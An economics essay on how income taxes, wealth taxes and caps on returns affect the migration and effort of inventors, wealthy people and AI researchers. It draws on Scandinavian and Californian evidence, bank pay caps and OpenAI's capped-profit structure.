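An inventor who moves also changes how much other people invent. Murata and Nakajima estimate that one additional top inventor raises the patent output of inventors already in the area by 6%. Those who had not worked for the same organisation or shared a patent with the newcomer still produced 4% more. They probably learned through ordinary contact in a place where many people do similar work.

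Good inventors tend to move to places that are already thriving, so simply comparing places with more and fewer arrivals would exaggerate how much newcomers help existing residents. The two economists therefore predicted arrivals from differences in state income tax. If New Jersey raises its top rate, some of its inventors will move to Silicon Valley for a reason unrelated to how well research there is going. If existing residents then patent more, the newcomers are a plausible cause.

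The 6% figure is more plausible for ordinary places than for Silicon Valley. The average area in the data gained about one top inventor every two and a half years, and its local inventors produced 86 patents a year, so a 6% increase from one arrival is about five patents. The area around Santa Clara gained about 22 top inventors a year and produced more than 4,300 patents, so the same increase would be 260 patents a year from one arrival, which is hard to believe. The same doubt applies to a simulation in which every state charges the average income tax. Murata and Nakajima find that the change in local patent output would then range from a 65% fall to a 72% rise, and that migration would account for almost three-quarters of the effect.

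The size of this effect is uncertain, but its direction is plausible, and it means a place loses more than one person's work when an inventor leaves. For the country as a whole, much of that loss is offset by gains in other areas.

### Denmark's discount for foreigners

In 1991 Denmark began letting highly paid foreigners pay a flat 25% tax for three years, when the ordinary top rate was 59% (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2011). By 2009 a foreigner had to earn more than €103,000 a year to qualify.

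The published version of *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners*, by Kleven, Landais and colleagues, compared foreigners who earned enough to meet the scheme's pay threshold with those who earned slightly less. The scheme doubled the number of highly paid foreigners relative to the other group. The elasticity of migration with respect to one minus the average tax rate was between 1.5 and 2. The average rate is the right one for a decision about where to live.

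Danes who had lived abroad for at least three years could also use the scheme, but few of them responded to it, according to the survey of research in *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners* (Rauh and Shyu, 2019). Among inventors, too, foreigners responded to tax far more than natives did.

Part of the discount went to employers. Kleven and colleagues found that when a foreigner's tax fell, their pay before tax fell too, probably because employers could bargain for a lower salary. If this also works in reverse, AI laboratories would have to raise foreign staff's pay to cover part of a new tax on them. The laboratories compete fiercely for researchers and can afford the higher salaries.

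But a researcher can spend three years in Copenhagen without selling a house or giving up a career elsewhere, so the response to a permanent tax difference could well be smaller.

### When the rich leave California

In November 2012, Californians passed Proposition 30, which raised income tax on high earners by up to three percentage points. It took the top rate to 13.3% and applied to the whole of 2012. Among people earning over $5 million, 1.5% had left the state after the 2011 tax year. A year later, once the higher rates applied, 2.125% did.

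Rauh and Shyu compared departures from the higher brackets with those from the 9.3% bracket, where the rate didn't change, and with earlier years. They estimate that the extra leavers took 0.8% of the top bracket's taxable income with them, the equivalent of 535 taxpayers out of 66,936. Many of these people faced a tax rise of less than the full three points because they could still deduct state tax from their federal taxable income. For those who earned over $5 million, the average tax rate rose by about two points.

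Varner, Young and Prohofsky had used the same tax records and found almost no effect. They counted people as leavers only if they stopped filing in California altogether. Rauh and Shyu also counted people who kept filing as non-residents, for example because they still owned rental property. The broader count seems right, because the Californian share of those people's income fell by about 84% within two years, and few very rich people cut every financial tie when they move.

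Even so, departures explain little of the lost revenue. Within two years, behavioural responses had offset 60.9% of what the tax rise would otherwise have raised, but leavers accounted for only 9.5% of the total response. The rest came from people who stayed and reported less income, which does not necessarily mean they worked less.

More people left in 2020, when offices closed and many employees could work from anywhere. An opinion article in City Journal reports that 3.7% of Californians who had earned over $5 million in 2019 left the state that year. Tax was part of the reason, since a 2018 federal limit on deducting state taxes had made living in California more expensive. But the timing suggests that many high earners had been staying in the state because they needed to be near an office.

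### Wealth taxes in Scandinavia

An annual wealth tax falls on what people own, so founders can owe it even if they never sell a share. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025) studies how wealth taxes affected migration in Sweden, which unexpectedly abolished its tax in 2007, and in Denmark, which reformed its own in the 1980s and 1990s. It compares households that had been liable for the Swedish tax with slightly less wealthy households that had not. After the repeal, the previously taxed households became 30% less likely to leave Sweden.

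That is a large proportional change, but from a small base. Adding one percentage point to an annual wealth tax reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run, and the Danish reforms gave similar results. For each additional dollar the tax raises, the government loses 22 cents to departures and 54 cents to changes in saving, investment and tax avoidance.

When an entrepreneur left Sweden, employment in the firms they owned fell by 33% and value added by 34%, mostly because some of the firms closed. Other Swedish companies absorbed 45% of the closed firms, and few workers suffered lasting losses. A one-point tax rise therefore had little effect on the whole economy, reducing employment by 0.02% and value added by 0.10%.

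These results may understate how AI founders would respond. Sweden exempted privately held businesses in which the owner had a stake of more than 25%, and from 1991 it exempted all shares in unlisted companies. A tax that covered founders' stakes in their own companies would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

Norway's experience suggests that researchers and founders might leave places that tax them more. Its wealth tax covers unlisted companies, although it values them below market value. In 2022 Norway raised the top rate from 0.85% to 1.1% and also raised the tax on dividends. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol 2025) compares households worth more than 100 million kroner (roughly $10 million) with less wealthy households whose average wealth tax rate barely changed. The share of the richer group leaving each year rose from 0.2% to more than 2%. After their owners left, firms had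 12.6% less revenue than firms whose owners stayed.

Blandhol's model predicts that the reform will eventually reduce Norway's wealth tax revenue by more than 80%, although total output would fall by only 1.3%. The revenue estimate depends on a single year of departures, and people who had been thinking of leaving for years may all have left at once. Norwegians who moved to Switzerland could also escape the tax unusually quickly, because a treaty ended their Norwegian tax liability on the day they left.

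#### How much can a government collect?

Boll and colleagues use studies of Spain and Switzerland, where wealth taxes vary by region, to estimate how much an annual wealth tax could raise in California. An extra percentage point of tax reduced taxable wealth by 8% to 10% in Spain and by about 10% in Switzerland. They use these figures to calculate the tax rate that would raise the most money.

Revenue is the tax rate τ times taxable wealth Z. A small rise dτ brings in Z × dτ from the people who stay and loses e × τ × Z × dτ from those who leave. The two are equal when

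τ = 1/e

and with e at 10 this gives a tax of 10% of wealth a year. At the much lower rate of 1%, departures would cost the state about 12 cents of every dollar it expected, including lost income tax.

The 10% revenue-maximising rate is an extrapolation, because the Spanish and Swiss studies cover millionaires and much lower tax rates. An annual tax would also shrink billionaires' fortunes over time, and when Boll and colleagues account for this, the rate falls to 3.8%. If departures from Norway continued, they would imply a far higher e and an even lower rate. The result for a tax of around 1% is more believable because it is close to rates governments have tried.

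The table lists the main estimates. The first four rows show the response to a 1% rise in the share of income that people keep, and the last two show the response to one extra percentage point of annual wealth tax.

| Who | Source | What changes | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-grown superstar inventors | Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva | Number in the country | up 0.03% |
| Foreign superstar inventors | Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva | Number in the country | up 0.6% to 1% |
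| American star scientists | Moretti and Wilson | Moves between states | up 1.8% |
| Highly paid foreigners in Denmark | Kleven and colleagues | Number in the country | up 1.5% to 2% |
| Wealthy Scandinavians | Jakobsen and colleagues | Number in the country | down 2% |
| Wealthy people in Spain and Switzerland | Boll and colleagues | Taxable wealth in the region | down 8% to 10% |

### California's Proposition 40

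In October 2025 a health workers' union proposed a one-time 5% tax on the worldwide wealth of California's billionaires. It wanted the money mainly to replace federal health funding that Congress had cut. The tax excluded directly held real estate and most pensions, and billionaires could spread the payments over five years.

The measure would have taxed people who lived in California on January 1, 2026, on what they owned on December 31, 2026. The final text appeared on November 26, 2025, so anyone who wanted to avoid the tax had about five weeks to end their California residency. The drafters chose the early residence date to prevent people from leaving during the campaign.

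More of them would probably have left if the tax had been announced earlier. Boll and colleagues cite an estimate that state estate taxes, which people can anticipate, reduce the number of billionaires on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans who die in the state by 35%. The average estate tax rate for those billionaires was 8.25%. Scaled down to a 5% rate, the estimate suggests a wealth tax announced well in advance would lose about 21% of its base.

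#### Who left before January 1?

Fortune (2026) reported that six prominent billionaires announced they had left California before the deadline. Economists at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, calculated in *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act* that those six held nearly 30% of the wealth the state hoped to tax. Much of it belonged to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

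Boll and colleagues reviewed the press reports on seven people and doubt that most of the reported movers had left in the legal sense.

- **Larry Page** had apparently spent most of his time in Florida since late December 2025. Of the very richest, he had the best case for having left in time.
- **Sergey Brin** divided his time between Nevada and California and still worked in person at Google's parent company, Alphabet, in Silicon Valley. He was probably still a Californian resident.
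- **Mark Zuckerberg** had bought property in Florida but still ran Meta from Silicon Valley, so he was almost certainly a resident.
- **Peter Thiel, Don Hankey and Travis Kalanick** seemed to have tried to cut their ties and may have succeeded.
- **Andy Fang** was only planning to move.

Saez, one of the three economists behind these judgements, gave the measure's drafters unpaid advice. Courts might have seen some of the cases differently, but the distinction between buying a house in Florida and leaving California is sound, and Zuckerberg's later behaviour supports it. The Hoover economists reported that he announced a move to Florida in February 2026. By October he had promised Meta he would stay in California for eight years, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). In return, Meta agreed to give him non-voting shares that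 he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company.

#### The rival revenue estimates

The estimates differed by a factor of more than three.

| Estimate | Wealth tax raised | Income tax lost |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsoring union | about $100 billion | not given |
| Boll and colleagues, main case | $104 billion | $0.15 billion a year |
| Boll and colleagues, if four billionaires left in time | $89 billion | $0.51 billion a year |
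| Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan adviser | tens of billions over several years | possibly up to $1 billion a year |
| Hoover economists | about $30 billion | enough to leave the state $38.9 billion worse off |

Hoover economists had earlier estimated that the 5% tax would raise $40 billion. They started with the $109.5 billion it would raise if nobody avoided it. Removing real estate and a few people who had left long before, chiefly Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, brought the figure to $94.2 billion. The six announced departures reduced it to $67.5 billion. The economists then cut it to $40 billion to allow for people who had left without announcing it, based on responses to European wealth taxes. This last step is the weakest, because the European taxes recur every year and gave people much longer to leave.

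The disagreement over income tax is mostly about how long the loss would last. If the tax raised $30 billion and still left California $38.9 billion worse off, the Hoover economists must have expected the state to lose about $69 billion in income tax. Boll and colleagues report that the Hoover estimate used a discount rate of 1.5%, at which a permanent loss is worth about 67 times its annual amount. That implies a loss of roughly $1 billion a year, close to the top of the Legislative Analyst's range. If the loss lasted only five years, it would total about $5 billion, and the state would gain about $25 billion even on Hoover's low revenue figure.

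David Gamage, a law professor who helped write the measure, objected that the Hoover economists assumed people would stay away forever because of a tax they pay once, as CPA Practice Advisor's *Will California's Billionaire Tax Pay Off?* reports. The Hoover economists reply that nobody would believe the tax was a one-off. California's 2012 income tax rise was also meant to be temporary, but voters later extended it to 2030. Proposition 40 would also have permanently removed a limit in the state constitution on taxing assets such as shares.

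Billionaires had good reason to fear another tax. But if they left because they expected more wealth taxes, a fair estimate should also include the revenue from those later taxes on the people who stayed. The Hoover calculation counts the departures but not that revenue, so its negative total is hard to accept.

#### The votes

Proposition 40 was losing 52.9% to 47.1% when the Associated Press called its defeat on November 9, 2026. Opponents had spent $378.4 million on this and related measures, more than ten times what supporters raised (Hong, 2026, *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*). Brin alone gave about $102 million. The measure's supporters said they would try again in 2028 if the state did not protect patients' healthcare (ABC News, 2026, *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires*).

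They will have to get past Proposition 42, which voters narrowly passed on the same day. It bans new state taxes on personal property, including business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, 2026). It led by 2.6 points with about 96% of the votes counted when the Associated Press said it was set to pass (Political Wire, *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes*, 2026). Any new wealth tax now requires another change to the state constitution.

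Proposition 42 also bans most retroactive taxes, according to Newsweek. An early residence date was Proposition 40's main defence against departures. Without one, a future Californian tax on the very rich would probably give them more time to leave.

### A new address or a new workplace

Many of the departures in this debate matter to state budgets but have little effect on AI research, because the people who move keep working for the same company. When Google co-founder Sergey Brin spends half his time in Nevada, for example, California may lose tax revenue, but he still works at Alphabet.

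Investors also kept putting money into Californian companies. Between 2006 and 2024, companies based in California received an average of 47.7% of the money invested in American start-ups. Boll and colleagues report that this share rose to 60.3% in 2025 and 81.6% in the first half of 2026, when the wealth tax was a real possibility. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, even though a higher valuation would have increased its founders' tax bills. The proposal did not scare investors away from the largest AI laboratories, but a few huge AI deals account for most of the rise, so the figures are a poor guide to investment in smaller companies.

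People can't always change their tax residence without being away from their work. To stop paying Norwegian tax, an owner must spend fewer than 61 days a year in the country and own no home there. Strict rules like these make it harder to avoid a tax by moving only on paper, but they also keep the owners who do leave away from their firms. That absence may be why the firms' revenue fell by 12.6%.

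Employees are less free to move than owners. A researcher who moves to Nevada must commute, persuade the laboratory to allow remote work, or quit. California also taxes non-residents' pay for work they do in the state, so a researcher who wants to avoid the tax has to move the work too. That costs the laboratory more than a change of residence alone, but it is also a much bigger step for the researcher.

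### What keeps AI researchers where they are

The concentration of AI work around San Francisco is probably the strongest reason to stay there. A researcher can change employers without moving house or changing their children's schools, and a couple can find two good jobs. These advantages are part of Z in the location formula, and they can outweigh a large tax difference. In Murata and Nakajima's data, the three areas that attracted the most top inventors from 1977 to 2009 were all in California.

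Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva found that inventors were much less sensitive to a country's tax rate if their employer did a large share of its research there. Inventors at multinational companies were more likely to take advantage of tax differences, perhaps because they could move abroad without changing employers. Both findings apply to AI laboratories, which do most of their research in a few places. The largest also have offices abroad, and employees can ask to transfer to them.

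People have a reason to stay in a cluster only while others stay too. A researcher who leaves San Francisco alone, without colleagues, gives up nearly everything that makes the place useful, but a laboratory that moves a whole team keeps much of it. A tax that makes individual researchers want to leave may therefore do less damage than one that leads a company to relocate.

Researchers depend on their employer more than on their location for computing power. Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips that only a few companies can pay for them. Staff use the chips remotely, often from hundreds of miles away, so a researcher can leave California and keep the same computing power, provided the employer agrees. A researcher who leaves for a university or a small start-up usually loses most of it. The prospect of that loss makes low-tax countries with no large laboratory less attractive.

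Visa rules can keep foreign researchers in the United States or discourage them from coming. An H-1B visa, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners, depends on a sponsoring employer, and people who leave the country while waiting for permanent residence may put their place at risk. That keeps some researchers where they are, whatever the tax rate, though losing a job can mean having to leave the country. For recruits who are still abroad, the difficulty of getting a visa is one reason to choose London or Toronto, and a higher tax would be another. There seems to be no good estimate of how much visas or computing power change AI researchers' response to tax.

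### Why a national tax is different

A federal tax still applies to people who move to Texas and to American citizens who move abroad, and those who give up their citizenship can face a large final tax bill. Boll and colleagues therefore expect the problem of departures to largely disappear under a federal wealth tax. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed Proposition 40 partly because he thought it would drive rich people and their companies out of the state, and said he would support a national tax on billionaires instead.

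Taxes affect where foreign researchers work far more than where home-grown ones do. Suppose Congress raised the tax on stock units by ten percentage points, taking a Californian's marginal rate from 53% to 63%. If top AI researchers responded as superstar inventors do, the United States would have 0.7% fewer home-grown stars and 21% fewer foreign ones. Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva report that immigrants make up roughly a quarter of Americans who work in innovation and entrepreneurship. If the same were true of top AI researchers, the total loss would be about 6%, nearly all of it foreign. The immigrant share at AI laboratories may well be higher.

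The 21% loss is probably too high for AI, because the elasticity is lower when more people have already chosen the country. If half of the best foreign AI researchers already work in the United States, the model's elasticity for them is about 0.5 instead of 1, and the loss falls to about 11%. Even so, a national tax could lose researchers to foreign competitors, a risk that a Californian tax mostly avoids. A researcher who leaves California for Texas can still work for an American laboratory, but one who decides to stay in London or Beijing may work for a foreign one.

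## What happens when rewards are capped or the inventor's share is cut?

A cap on returns works like a tax with a marginal rate of zero below the cap and 100% above it. People who never reach the cap lose nothing, whereas a higher top tax rate takes something from everyone in the top bracket. The cap's effect on a decision made today therefore depends on how likely people think they are to reach the cap.

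### A 100-fold cap

Suppose an investor puts $1 million into a start-up. She has a 10% chance of getting back ten times her money and a much smaller chance of getting back 1,000 times. Otherwise she loses everything. A cap then limits her to 100 times what she put in.

| Chance of a 1,000-fold return | Average return without the cap | Average return with the cap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 times | 2 times | 82% |
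| 0.1% | 2 times | 1.1 times | 45% |
| 0.01% | 1.1 times | 1.01 times | 8% |

Say she needs an average return of 1.5 times her money to accept the risk. With a 1% chance of the jackpot, she invests with or without the cap, so the cap takes $9 million from her on average but the start-up still gets its funding. With a 0.01% chance, she refuses either way. The cap changes her decision only when the chance is 0.1%, because the investment is then worthwhile only with the full jackpot. So the same cap can take most of an investor's expected gain without deterring her, or deter her by taking less than half of it. But nobody can measure the chance of a 1,000-fold return when the investment is made.

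A flat tax would need a rate of 82% to take as much on average as the cap does in the first case, and it would cut the return on an ordinary tenfold success to 1.8 times. The cap doesn't reduce that return. This is why schemes that take only from extreme outcomes are attractive, such as the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any enormous profits.

Employees may care about a cap even less than investors do, for the same reason that a tax on only the jackpot hardly deters a cautious engineer. Suppose she has $500,000 in savings and a $100,000 stock grant that has a 1% chance of growing 1,000-fold and otherwise becomes worthless. The cap costs her $900,000 on average, but if her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth, it is only as bad for her as losing about $11,000 for sure.

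Shares close to the cap encourage caution, because someone whose stake has grown 99-fold under a 100-fold cap gains almost nothing from further growth and can still lose a great deal. Once the shares reach the cap, they give the holder no reason to make the company more valuable. An employer can restore the incentive with a new grant at the current share price, since the cap on those shares is measured from that price.

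### Norway's professors

The closest natural experiment is a Norwegian reform that cut the inventor's share from the first dollar. Until 2003, university researchers in Norway owned their inventions outright, under a rule called the professor's privilege. The reform gave most of the rights to the universities and left researchers with about a third of the income.

Hvide and Jones (2018) used records of Norway's workers, firms and patents to see who started companies and who patented before and after the reform. Other Norwegians kept the same rights throughout, so changes in their rates show roughly what would have happened at the universities without the reform. The rates at which university researchers started companies and patented both fell by 50%. Measures of the quality of their start-ups and patents also fell.

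A two-thirds cut in the share that inventors keep, followed by a 50% fall in output, implies an elasticity of about 0.63, lower than the 1.09 that Akcigit and colleagues found for American inventors in companies. For a Californian whose tax rate on stock units rises from 53% to 63%, the lower elasticity implies a 14% fall in output instead of 23%.

Quality fell, whereas the model built by Bell and colleagues predicts a rise. But the fall may partly reflect inventions that went unrecorded as university work. A professor with a brilliant idea had the most to lose from sharing it with the university, and so the most reason to resign before starting a company, put the company in a relative's name, or let a firm apply for the patent in return for a consulting fee. If the best ideas left the university records in these ways, the number and average quality of those remaining would drop even if professors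 invented just as much. Transferring ownership alone wouldn't cause this drop in patents, because a patent names its inventors whoever owns it.

The other objection is that the universities managed the inventions badly. They had little experience of selling technology, and researchers now had to go through an office that might be slow or misjudge an idea's value. The reform took away researchers' control as well as money, and the 50% fall reflects both. American universities also usually hold most of the rights, as Hvide and Jones point out, yet many successful start-ups come out of them. This suggests that better management could have made the fall smaller, although American founders also find it easier to raise money.

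Neither objection seems large enough to explain the halving of both start-ups and patents. Employees of AI laboratories should respond less than the professors did, because a researcher who stops inventing at an AI company will eventually lose the job, whereas a Norwegian professor could give up on a start-up and still have a secure salary and a full day's work. But a researcher deciding whether to leave a laboratory and found a company is in much the same position as the professors, and a cut in founders' shares could well deter a similar proportion.

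### Pay caps at rescued American firms

Limits on bankers' pay are a different test from a 100-fold cap on start-up returns, because the executives covered already earn more than the limit and know they will lose money.

In 2008 the US government began rescuing banks and carmakers through the Troubled Asset Relief Program, and Congress restricted pay at the rescued firms. Kenneth Feinberg, appointed by the Treasury, set the pay of the 25 best-paid employees at each of the seven firms that received exceptional help, including Citigroup, General Motors and the insurer AIG. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Executive Compensation Restrictions in the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2011), he generally limited cash pay to $500,000 and required much of the rest to be in shares that executives could sell only over several years. Their total pay fell by an average of 54.8% between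 2008 and 2009.

Kenneth Feinberg reported in March 2010 that 84% of the executives whose pay he had cut the previous October were still at their firms, though a weak economy had left them with few places to go. In *Final Report of Special Master Kenneth R. Feinberg*, Feinberg (2010) called his own programme a success and was encouraged by the remaining firms' record of keeping top employees and hiring from outside. The Congressional Oversight Panel complained that he had not explained his decisions well enough for outsiders to tell whether they had caused people to leave.

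The panel also doubted that paying executives in shares would make them careful. A rescued company's share price is so low that it can rise much further than it can fall, which rewards gambling.

Hundreds of other banks took bailout money under looser limits. A study described by Boston College found more executive turnover at banks that accepted the money than at those that refused it, but no difference in later lending or in capital ratios, a measure of financial strength. Banks that accepted help may have been in worse shape and more willing to replace their managers anyway. The limits also gave executives a reason to repay the government quickly, because they could escape the limits without changing jobs once their bank had repaid. An individual employee doesn't have that option under an income tax.

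### The EU bonus cap

In 2013 the European Union capped bankers' bonuses at 200% of their fixed salary but didn't limit their total pay. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023), in *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, found that banks made up for smaller bonuses by raising fixed pay.

Executive turnover also rose, as the industry had warned, but the increase came from chief executives of poorly performing banks, whose departure a bank might welcome. The ratio was meant to discourage reckless risks. Colonnello and colleagues found no reduction in risk-taking, though they describe this evidence as only suggestive. IWH's *Study on Europe's top bankers*, a summary from the German institute where they did the research, reports that some risk indicators rose. Koetter's explanation is that a guaranteed salary "acts like insurance" because the banker gets paid even if the gamble fails.

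British banks fared somewhat differently, perhaps because they also faced a national code that made them defer bonuses. These banks did reduce risk but lost more chief executives than American banks or other British firms, according to a study by Kleymenova and Tuna summarised in Graham Rozen's *Effectiveness of Executive Compensation Cap Law* (2024).

### Israel's limit on total pay

Israel went further in April 2016, when its parliament limited the total pay of executives at banks, insurers and investment firms to 35 times that of the firm's lowest-paid worker, or roughly 2.5 million shekels a year (about $650,000 at the time). Shares and bonuses counted towards the limit, so firms couldn't avoid it by changing the form of pay.

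Graham Rozen, an economist at the Bank of Israel, compared 17 listed financial firms that had been paying more than the cap with 19 others that the law didn't cover or that had been paying less. In the years after the law, average pay fell by 27% among the executives it affected and rose by 5% among the rest. Salaries and benefits made up 62% of the affected executives' pay in 2013, 77% in 2016 and 83% in 2019. Bank Leumi, one of the country's two biggest banks, dropped bonuses for its chief executive and chairman and paid the whole capped sum as fixed salary, according to Globes' *Leumi cuts exec pay as new law bites*.

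The cap also became something of a target, as pay at the affected firms rose towards 2.5 million shekels from below as well as falling towards it from above. Theoretical work by Dittmann and colleagues had predicted a related problem, that limits on what executives end up receiving lead firms to pay more for mediocre performance.

Graham Rozen counted resignations at the affected firms in the 39 months before the law and the 39 months after it. Resignations rose after the law, and the increase was largest among the people who stood to lose the most.

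| Group at the affected firms | Resignations before | Resignations after |
|---|---|---|
| All managers and directors | 48 | 56 |
| Those among the firm's five best paid | 15 | 27 |
| Those who had been paid over 2.5 million shekels | 8 | 15 |

Seven extra departures from the top group is a small number to base a conclusion on. An earlier study by Abudy and colleagues, which covered more firms and counted departures differently, found no rise in turnover. But the Israeli press reported the same difficulty. Globes' *Salary cap hampers search for bank CEOs* lists several senior executives who resigned, including one at Leumi who was openly angry about the cap.

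Globes' *Banks to provide NIS 200m for exec pay law gaffe* reported that banks were setting aside about 200 million shekels because they expected dozens of veteran staff to leave before the executive pay law reduced their severance pay. An AI company could face a similar rush if a government announced a cap on rewards that staff had already earned but could still collect by quitting.

The firms' share prices did no worse than those of the comparison group and may have done better. Their return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) fell, but not at firms that kept the same chief executive. So the departures may have reduced profitability in a way that investors didn't notice or didn't mind. Graham Rozen found no change in risk-taking, whether measured by share price volatility, debt or the estimated chance of default.

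She concludes that the executives had been paid more than they were worth to shareholders. If she is right, the cap mostly took away a windfall. Her conclusion is plausible for a banking industry with few competitors, and her later work supports it. Graham Rozen (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Executive Compensation Restriction*, found that pay above 2.5 million shekels also fell substantially at companies that the law did not cover. Executives move between these companies and the banks, so the companies could offer less once the banks were paying less. But pay fell even at companies that had exchanged no executives with the banks, which suggests that boards adopted the legal limit as a standard.

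This later result also weakens the earlier comparison, because if the law lowered pay at some comparison firms, the gap between the two groups understates its effect on pay. Restricted executives would also have had fewer well-paid places to go, so a cap that didn't lower pay elsewhere might have caused more departures.

AI laboratories probably wouldn't copy a rival's cap in this way. Israeli boards seem to have welcomed an excuse to pay less, while AI companies bid against each other for a small number of researchers. If one company had to cap its pay, the others could more easily recruit its staff. An AI company capped alone is therefore likely to lose more people than the Israeli figures suggest. Each company would lose fewer if the whole industry were capped.

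### OpenAI's capped return

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In March 2019 it set up OpenAI LP, a company that could accept investment but remained under the non-profit's control. OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with everything above that going to the non-profit. It negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected caps to be lower in later rounds. The first investors included Khosla Ventures and a charitable foundation belonging to LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman (Fortune, 2019). When Microsoft invested later that year, OpenAI wouldn't disclose Microsoft's cap.

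In its announcement, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, OpenAI gave recruitment as one reason for its new structure. The structure would let the company raise capital and offer employees start-up-like equity, though their returns would be capped too. A non-profit has no shares to give, so even capped returns were a large improvement for staff.

Early critics said the cap was too high to matter. TechCrunch pointed out that someone who invested $10 million would have to make $1 billion before the non-profit received anything, and reported worries that OpenAI would become like any other AI start-up. OpenAI had already said that, if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff.

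The cap came to matter sooner than the critics expected. OpenAI's valuation reached $300 billion in 2025, and a contributor to the online discussion *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* calculated that first-round investors would already have hit the cap if the company had been worth $3 billion or less in 2019. This calculation leaves out the dilution from new stakes issued to later investors and employees. If dilution had halved the first investors' share, a $3 billion starting valuation would have given them a 50-fold return, well below the 100-fold limit.

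By then OpenAI had reportedly loosened the cap. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post compiling statements from the company and journalists, cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI hadn't acknowledged the change. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would double in about four years and pass 1,000-fold in 13. It would limit an investor only if the company kept growing faster than 20% a year for a long time.

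#### Why OpenAI removed it

In December 2024 OpenAI said that it needed far more capital than it had imagined, and that people investing such large sums wanted conventional equity. SoftBank, the Japanese company that led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025, could reduce its commitment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave another reason for dropping the cap in a letter to employees in May 2025. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it seemed that a single company might dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. The argument has merit. Investors would accept a cap from the only company that could produce a 1,000-fold return, but once several companies might do so, they can invest in one without a cap.

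OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. Investors and employees received ordinary shares with no limit on their value. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received about 26% of it. It also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Critics thought the non-profit had given up too much. In an April 2025 open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, former OpenAI employees, academics and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. They argued, among other things, that removing the caps would give shareholders the largest possible gains, which the caps had reserved for the public. If OpenAI does moderately well, the non-profit's 26% stake will be worth far more than its old, uncertain claim on profits above the caps. But the old claim could have been worth much more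 than the stake if the company becomes overwhelmingly profitable, which is the outcome the caps were designed for.

### Did the cap hurt recruitment?

OpenAI's stated reasons for removing the cap were about investors and competition. SoftBank's terms show that OpenAI's structure made it harder to raise money, but not how much of this was due to the cap and how much to the non-profit's control. It is less clear whether the cap also put off researchers.

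OpenAI grew from about 100 people in early 2019 to several thousand by late 2025, all under the capped structure. In October 2025, a few weeks before the cap ended, its staff sold about $6.6 billion of their holdings at a valuation of $500 billion. So the cap did not stop OpenAI from hiring thousands of people or making its employees rich, though OpenAI could have lost some candidates to companies without a cap. ChatGPT also made OpenAI famous during those years, and that alone would have attracted many applicants.

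The seven founders of Anthropic left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 to start a company with ordinary shares, which have made them billionaires. But such fortunes looked remote at the time, and the founders have mostly said they left because of concerns about safety and OpenAI's direction.

The cap was probably too high to matter to most recruits. Someone who joined when OpenAI was worth $30 billion would have reached a 100-fold limit only after the company passed $3 trillion. This assumes that employees had the same cap as the first investors, but *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* could not establish how employee equity worked. With a tenfold limit, the same recruit would have reached the cap at $300 billion, OpenAI's valuation in early 2025.

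Even a tight limit on the multiple needn't limit what a person earns, because the employer can make the grant bigger. If each unit of equity can grow only half as much, OpenAI can offer twice as many units or a higher salary, just as European banks raised fixed pay when they could no longer pay large bonuses. When Meta recruited several OpenAI researchers with very large offers in the summer of 2025, OpenAI could respond with salary and new equity. Larger grants dilute the other holders, so investors bear part of the cost of keeping a researcher.

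A company can't compensate investors for a cap as cheaply as it can employees. A lower entry price would give an investor a bigger stake, but the cap is a multiple of the money invested, so the most that $10 million can earn would stay the same. This difference may explain why the complaints about OpenAI's structure came from investors. A limit on each employee's total earnings, like Israel's limit on executives, would leave an AI company much less room to make up the loss. The best test of OpenAI's own cap would be to compare how often candidates with similar offers chose a rival over OpenAI before and after October 2025.

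## Does sudden wealth make skilled people slow down or quit?

Norway's professors produced less after losing part of their reward, but many AI researchers have gained so much that they never need to work again. If wealth makes people quit, taking part of a windfall could keep some of them at work, provided the tax's income effect outweighs its substitution effect. Which effect is larger depends on how much a person already owns and whether the tax falls on past gains or future pay.

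### When a tax delays retirement

A hypothetical researcher will retire once she has $10 million, and she saves $2 million a year from her pay. The table shows how much longer she must work if she owns $8 million, $15 million or $60 million of vested shares, ignoring any growth in her savings.

| Vested shares | No new tax | One-time 40% tax on her shares | 40% tax on future pay only |
|---|---|---|---|
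| $8 million | 1 year | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| $15 million | none | 6 months | none |
| $60 million | none | none | none |

A technical employee with $15 million in shares could retire today if they were untaxed. A 40% tax would leave her with $9 million, so she would work for another six months. If her shares were worth $60 million, she would keep $36 million after the tax and could still leave whenever she liked.

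If everyone had the same $10 million target, the one-time tax would keep only people with between $10 million and $16.7 million from retiring immediately. About 800 Anthropic employees, or 15% of the staff, would fall in this range if fortunes there match Hill's estimates and follow a Pareto distribution. At a rate of 5%, as in California's Proposition 40, fewer than 100 employees would be in the affected range. These numbers are rough because people's targets vary and much of this wealth has yet to vest, but a small levy would still keep few people from retiring.

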